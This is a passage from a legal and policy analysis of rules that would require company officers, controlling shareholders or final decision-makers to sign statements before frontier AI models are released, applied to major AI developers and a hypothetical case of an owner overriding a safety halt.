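| Company | Officer design | Controller design adds | Last-word design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | A senior officer of the entity that trains Gemini, perhaps Demis Hassabis | Sundar Pichai for Alphabet; Larry Page; Sergey Brin | Hassabis, or Pichai if he overrules him |
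| Meta | The technology chief | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, if he settles the matter |
| SpaceX | A senior officer of the xAI subsidiary that trains Grok | Elon Musk, for himself and for SpaceX | Musk, if he settles the matter |
| OpenAI | The technology chief | The Foundation's eleven directors, including Sam Altman and Zico Kolter; probably Satya Nadella for Microsoft | Members of the safety committee who voted to allow the release; otherwise Altman |
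| Anthropic | The technology chief | The seven members of Founder LLC and the five trustees | Dario Amodei, or the directors who voted for the release |

Page and Brin each hold roughly 45% of Alphabet's Class B shares, so the 25% test covers both without proof that they act together. The test also covers Anthropic's trust, which holds all the Class T shares.

The test probably also covers Microsoft, because of its 27% stake in OpenAI. That looks too broad, since Microsoft has influence over OpenAI but does not control it. However, Microsoft would only have to state that it had not interfered, and that statement would be useful if it ever did interfere.

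Anthropic's entry in the last column depends on who approves its releases. The company has said its board is ultimately responsible for approving the deployment of new frontier models. If that is still its practice, the directors who vote for a release would sign, not Amodei alone.

### When someone above overrules a halt

On Monday, Tarn's safety staff advise a six-week halt, and the chief executive of Tarn Models agrees. On Wednesday, Marsh calls and orders the release for Friday.

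Under the officer design, Iyer could truthfully sign that the company ran the tests and that safety staff objected. The regulator would learn of the objection, but it would learn of Marsh's call only if Iyer knew about it and the law also required Iyer to report pressure from above. If Iyer refused to sign, Marsh could have a new technology chief appointed.

Under the controller design, Marsh would have to disclose the call, lie about it or refuse to sign. Because safety staff had objected, Friday's release would have to wait until Marsh signed or ten days had passed. Under the last-word design, the chief executive would write down the call and Marsh would have to confirm it. Marsh would then sign as the decider.

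The model could still ship under all three designs, because a signature rule identifies the person responsible without forbidding the decision. A legislature that wants a stronger rule could require two weeks' notice to the regulator whenever someone signs for an override. Under the FRONTIER Act, that notice would give the Secretary of Commerce a chance to suspend the release beforehand.

The result varies among real companies. If Hassabis backed a halt and Pichai overruled him, Pichai would disclose the decision on Alphabet's behalf, while Page and Brin could truthfully sign that they had taken no part in it. Zuckerberg or Musk would have to sign under both the controller and last-word designs.

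Altman is not a controller of OpenAI, and he would make a controller's statement only because he sits on the Foundation's board. If he left that board but stayed on as chief executive, the controller design would no longer require a statement from him. The design has a similar gap at Anthropic. If its head, Dario Amodei, backed a halt and four directors outvoted him, the trust and the founders might all truthfully report no interference. Only the last-word design would be sure to identify the four directors.

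### Hard cases

**A five-member trust that only appoints directors.** Anthropic's trustees don't vote on releases, so under the last-word design they would normally sign nothing. Gadinis (2026) writes in his teaching slides that a company's legal form allocates authority over safety but does not direct how people use it. Trustees could influence a release without mentioning it, for example by removing three directors who had voted for a halt and choosing replacements who then voted to release. The controller clause covers removing someone for giving safety advice, but the trustees could claim another reason. A drafter could add a presumption of override that applies if a removal came within 90 days of an objection and the decision then changed, unless the trustees had recorded a different reason at the time. Removing directors to stop a release would not count as an override.

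If Founder LLC had seven members, decided by majority and voted 4–3 to press Anthropic's directors for a release, the four would have to disclose it and the three would have to state that they had voted against it. If the LLC counted only the votes cast, three members could outvote two while two abstained, even though the abstainers could have defeated the proposal by voting against it. Abstainers should therefore have to state that they abstained, so that nobody can stay out of the record by keeping silent. Four founders who skipped the vote and pressed the chief executive in person would be "acting with others" and would also have to disclose it.

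An index fund with 8% of the votes in Tarn Holdings is not a controller under the clause, but a pension fund with 30% of one voting class is, even if it has never spoken to the management. The pension fund could sign a standard statement for each covered decision. To cut the paperwork, the law could let a passive fund like this promise once a year not to give instructions on those decisions, and require it to report at once if it broke the promise.

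If the parent company, Tarn Holdings, were abroad, an American court might struggle to collect a fine from it or make its chief executive appear. The law could require each foreign controller to appoint a local agent and accept the court's authority before the developer releases a model in the United States. A foreign parent could then block a release by refusing, but one that wants the model released has strong reason to cooperate. A parent owned by a foreign state may claim immunity, in which case the practical sanction is to keep the model off the market. If proxy holders run the subsidiary, they would sign as controllers, and the foreign owner would still have to state that it had given no instructions.

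**Oral instructions.** The written confirmation matters most if Marsh later denies the call. Without it, the chief executive has no instruction to rely on and must either keep the halt or sign for the release personally. This prevents Marsh from having the order obeyed while denying having given it. Hints are harder to deal with. If Marsh says only that it would be a shame to miss the first of the month, the chief executive can ask in writing whether that is an order, but may be too frightened to do so.

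### Objections

Under the officer design, a company could appoint a signer with a grand title and no power. Under the last-word design, that signer would not count as the decider if somebody else settled the matter, and messages or phone records may show who did. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also ask whether anyone had ever used or tested the power to stop, since until then the company has only claimed that it exists. A regulator could watch a drill in which the signer orders a short halt and see whether people comply. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. One drill could therefore test both the shutdown equipment and the signer's authority.

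Good trustees might refuse to serve, a serious risk at Anthropic, where trustees have no financial stake to compensate them for legal danger. The controller clause limits that danger by requiring each trustee to make a statement only about their own conduct. A trustee who has never pressed anyone over a release can sign quickly and would not be liable if the model later caused harm. Some might still refuse, because even an unfounded investigation is unpleasant and expensive. The law could let the company pay their legal costs unless a court found that they had lied.

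Signers might also avoid learning bad news. Tsetis says personal responsibility made him want to hear about problems early, but he is describing his own company, and a rule that punishes only knowing lies encourages the opposite. Safety staff should therefore send their advice directly to each officer who must sign, with no manager editing it, and the officer should acknowledge it. Controllers have less room to claim ignorance because their statement covers their own actions. Marsh, for example, knows about the phone call, even though he or she may not know the test results.

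American limits on compelled speech pose a legal risk to a signature rule. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services. Courts have been more skeptical of laws that make companies give opinions. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the state probably could not make online businesses assess and report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. Those reports were for the state's attorney general, so a court may strike down a rule even if the statements it requires are kept from the public. A requirement to sign an opinion that a model's risks are acceptable would be open to the same challenge. A statement of who gave which instruction on what date is much closer to a fact, though no court has ruled on a requirement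 like this one.

Individuals also have a constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. If overriding safety advice were a crime, Marsh could refuse to disclose an override. The model clauses weaken the grounds for refusing because they leave the override lawful and would penalise the failure to report it truthfully.

The state where a company is incorporated governs its internal affairs, meaning the relations among its shareholders, directors and officers, so New York probably could not suspend Marsh's votes in a Delaware company. It has a stronger case for requiring signatures before a developer releases a model in New York, because that regulates business done in the state without changing anyone's voting rights. New York's ownership filing already works this way. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. For an existing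 company, its home state (Delaware for Anthropic, Texas for SpaceX) or Congress would have to make that change.

Congress can override the internal affairs rule, so a federal statute could include the suspension of votes. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that in September 2026 senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care. Signed statements from controllers could form part of that proof. The measure was unlikely to pass, and it would also have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, possibly including a signature rule.
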